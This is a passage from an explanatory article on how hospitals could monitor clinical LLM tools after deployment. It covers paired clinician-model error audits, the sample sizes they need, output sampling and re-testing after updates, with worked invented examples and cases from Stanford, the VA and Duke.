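A central team would run this. Automatic measures would screen outputs often, and people would review the flagged ones. The hospital would also name someone to find the cause of each fault and fix it. In the long-records example, staff fix the fault by adding a step that shortens the input to all three tools. They would then test related models for the same weakness, since many LLMs learned from similar text. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend keeping example inputs for every tool, so that staff can confirm that a fault is shared and that the repair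 works. The same repair may not suit every task.

The central team can monitor only the tools it knows about. A doctor who has written her own prompt for summarising referrals may never mention it, so Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to reward staff who register such uses. They also admit that the whole arrangement would be expensive, and suggest that a small hospital use basic safety controls and have someone read a sample of the summaries.

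### Sorting errors into four groups

Capability-based monitoring might show that a model reasons badly about kidney disease, but not whether the hospital's doctors know enough to notice. The paired-error audit proposed by Amoei and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's. Evaluators then give a fixed version of the model the same information and score both answers against a standard they chose in advance. This table shows the results of the invented audit of 1,000 cases described earlier.

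| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Seeing the model's answer might help the clinician correct her mistake in the 80 cases where only she was wrong, but it might also lead her to change a right answer in the 60 where only the model was wrong. Both were wrong in 15 cases, called double faults. This rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if their errors were unrelated.

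The correlation between the errors is only about 0.10, but it still reduces the clinician's chances of catching the model's mistakes. Working alone, she answered 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong correctly. If her errors had been unrelated to the model's, she would have answered about 68 correctly, or about eight more.

Some overlap in errors is likely because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. But a comparison of physicians and LLMs on 2,133 vignettes found that the models' errors were more similar to one another's than to the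 physicians', so a human check may catch errors that a second model would miss.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if double faults exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. This limit could lead a hospital to reject a better model. Suppose a new model is wrong in only ten of the 1,000 cases, and the clinician is also wrong in five of those. Independence predicts about one double fault, so the new model's ratio is about 5, far above the limit. Yet it produces a third as many double faults as the old model and could help the clinician avoid 90 of her 95 errors. If improved models fail mainly on the hardest cases, the ratio may rise while care gets safer. The double-fault rate and the harm those cases could do seem better guides. Amoei and colleagues do want a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

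The audit also has to be repeated with clinicians using the model, because the first round measures only which errors they could catch. The physicians who abandoned correct answers when CORA's citations seemed to support wrong ones would have looked much safer in the first round.

### Why 1,000 cases may not be enough

A thousand cases can be enough to reject a tool. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which is entirely above the limit of about 0.86% (1.2 × 0.71%).

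Approving a tool is much harder. Suppose the errors are unrelated, so that 1,000 cases contain about seven double faults on average. The whole interval falls below the limit only if the audit finds two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a tool would pass 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. By the same method, a 90% chance of passing would require roughly 40,000 cases. If each case took an expert ten minutes, 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

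When the interval includes the limit, the hospital must judge more cases or restrict where it uses the tool. Several hospitals could share the work, but one hospital's result may not hold in another. Amoei and colleagues stress that overlap depends on the task, the mix of cases, the model version and the workflow.

### An audit with residents

The result also depends on which clinicians take part. Suppose residents answer the same 1,000 cases and get 300 wrong, including 45 of the 75 that the model gets wrong. If the errors were independent, we would expect 22.5 double faults, so the ratio is 2.0, slightly better than the experienced clinicians' 2.1. But the residents correctly answer only 30 of the cases the model gets wrong, half as many as the experienced clinicians. A hospital that audits its specialists and then has residents do the checking will overestimate its protection against the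 model's errors.

These invented residents would also gain more from the model, which could prevent 255 of their errors instead of 80. So the same audit could be grounds for giving residents the tool and for not relying on them to check it.

Disagreements are also less informative when residents check the answers. Amoei and colleagues would send each disagreement to an independent second clinician. The experienced group would disagree with the model in at least 140 cases, and the model would be wrong in 60 of those. The residents would disagree with it in at least 285 cases, but they would be right and the model wrong in only 30. Both totals are minimums because two wrong answers may also differ. Experts would need twice as much time to settle the residents' disagreements, and they would spend most of it correcting the residents.

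### Which outputs to read

Once a tool is in use, a random sample gives the clearest estimate of how often it fails, but the sample must be large to detect rare errors. If reviewers read 300 random outputs and find no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At the hospital group with 10,000 outputs a day, that would be up to 100 severe errors daily.

Reviewers can find more errors per hour by sampling risky outputs, such as drug doses or plans for patients with unusual symptoms. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends analysing these samples separately from the random one. Combining them without adjustment would make the tool look worse than it is.

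They also want clinicians to review random cases that an automatic checker did not flag. If cases are reviewed when the checker and a clinician disagree, some cases where they agree should be reviewed too, since both may have made the same mistake. Reviewers should not see the checker's result beforehand. In the plan by Kellogg and colleagues, people mostly review flagged cases, so it would need these extra samples to work.

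When errors are rare, a checker's rate of agreement with clinicians can be as misleading as a reviewer's accuracy. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example in which a checker agrees with clinicians on 90 notes in each of two sets of 100. It catches 45 of the 50 unsafe notes in the first set but none of the five in the second.

### After an update, and when to stop

An audit applies only to the version tested. Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after any material change to the model, but concede that this will be hardest where vendors update often. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise hospitals to require vendors to point out changes that might affect safety.

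Repeat audits can cost less than the first. The clinicians' unaided answers stay the same when the model changes, so a hospital could store them and rerun only the model. Canvas Medical, which sells patient-record software, reused clinicians' work in a similar way to test its note-taking tool. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, report that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on criteria for good notes in 823 cases. Testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing.

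Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the increase came when Canvas switched to newer underlying models, while its changes to the prompts made little difference. Even in the last version, a quarter of the notes scored 80% or less. Canvas was evaluating its own product, but the evaluation shows that repeat testing can take little work once experts have done the first round.

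But stored cases cannot show how well a tool works for new kinds of patient, so Abou Mrad and colleagues propose adding new cases. They also warn that a test set stops being independent once developers use its results to revise the tool.

Finding a fault protects patients only if someone can act on it. Amoei and colleagues want named people with the power to pause a tool. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care already uses. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what they should do. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for a busy department to dismiss a month of poor results.

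Stopping a tool can also be dangerous. If an LLM flags urgent patient messages, switching it off may leave them waiting in a long queue. Joyce and colleagues therefore want a substitute workflow ready before a tool goes live, and Abou Mrad and colleagues want hospitals to check that the fallback works. For discharge summaries, the fallback is presumably a resident who can still write one without the tool.

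### Harm before the pattern appears

The main objection to monitoring is that patients come to harm while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a hospital produces 500 discharge summaries a day, and a software change raises the share with a serious omission from 1% to 3%. Reviewers read 50 summaries at random each day, and the team investigates if they find eight or more faulty ones in a week. At the 1% rate, chance would trigger an investigation once or twice a year. At 3%, the team would have about an 82% chance of noticing after one week, if the reviewers missed nothing. By then about 105 patients would have gone home with a faulty summary, and the reviewers would have read only about ten of those summaries.

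Reading every summary would not necessarily work better. A resident who caught a quarter of the errors, as the Chinese trainees did, would stop about 26 that week and miss 79. The same would happen the following week unless someone collected her corrections and noticed the increase. Monitoring is better at ending a fault, but individual review protects some patients from the first day. A hospital that can afford both should use them for decisions that could kill someone.

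Some checks, such as the paired-error audit, can happen before any patient is exposed to a model's answers. Amoei and colleagues also want buyers to secure the right to run a model silently, on real cases but without showing staff its answers. A silent run can catch faults that exist at launch but not those that a later update introduces.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes software that estimates how uncertain another AI's reading of a brain scan is and alerts the clinician at the time. This only partly solves the problem of checking individual cases, because a treatment plan can be wrong in many more ways than a reading of whether a scan shows bleeding.

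After finding a fault, a hospital can also contact the affected patients if it knows which records the tool helped write. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). FedScoop reports that the VA also had no way to identify records created with AI and search them for safety problems. According to VA OIG, the department had classed its note-taking tool as high-impact, which triggered testing and oversight requirements. It had not done the same for the general chat tools that clinicians also used, which leaders compared to search engines.

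### Hospitals that have come close

No hospital appears to have published a test of either proposal. Amoei and colleagues call their framework conceptual and know of no site that has published the four-way count for its own clinicians and model.

Stanford's hospitals have come closest to capability-based monitoring, though they don't use the term. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chatbot inside the patient record. Staff across many departments used it for 23,000 sessions in about three months. Because users can ask it anything, the monitoring team sorted the queries by task and found that summaries were the most common, at about 30%. The team then analysed a 10% sample of conversations, which included 719 summaries.

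Those summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support. The record contradicted 1.60 of these and contained nothing to support the other 0.73. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim. This count does not include omissions. An earlier review by hand had found mainly confused dates, wrong numbers and actions attributed to the wrong person. Users' ratings would not have revealed these errors, because only about 5% of users gave feedback, and 73% of their ratings of patient-history summaries were positive.

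Stanford has seven other tools that each do one fixed job, such as identifying patients who might benefit from hospice care. Staff keep separate test cases for each tool and rerun them when the underlying model changes. Kellogg and colleagues consider this task-by-task method impractical at scale, but it is manageable with seven tools. The published results include no example of the main benefit that Kellogg and colleagues predict, in which a fault in one tool leads staff to repair another.

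Other hospitals have built parts of such a system. Joyce and colleagues report that Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, so that a specialist can review any incident in which AI may have played a part. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how a panel rated possible measures for importance and feasibility, starting with note-taking software. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) presents a dashboard for tracking AI tools across a hospital.

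Good scores on such dashboards can reflect clinicians' satisfaction, which the Israeli study suggested is weak evidence that notes contain few errors. For example, Duke's institute for health innovation (DIHI, 2026) reports that clinicians gave AI-written notes on patients' social needs average quality scores above 4.75 out of 5. The tool has produced these notes for 13,491 hospital stays.

Most AI tools probably get less attention than these. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest evidence on monitoring in live use came from a few studies, mainly in rich countries and disproportionately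 in radiology.
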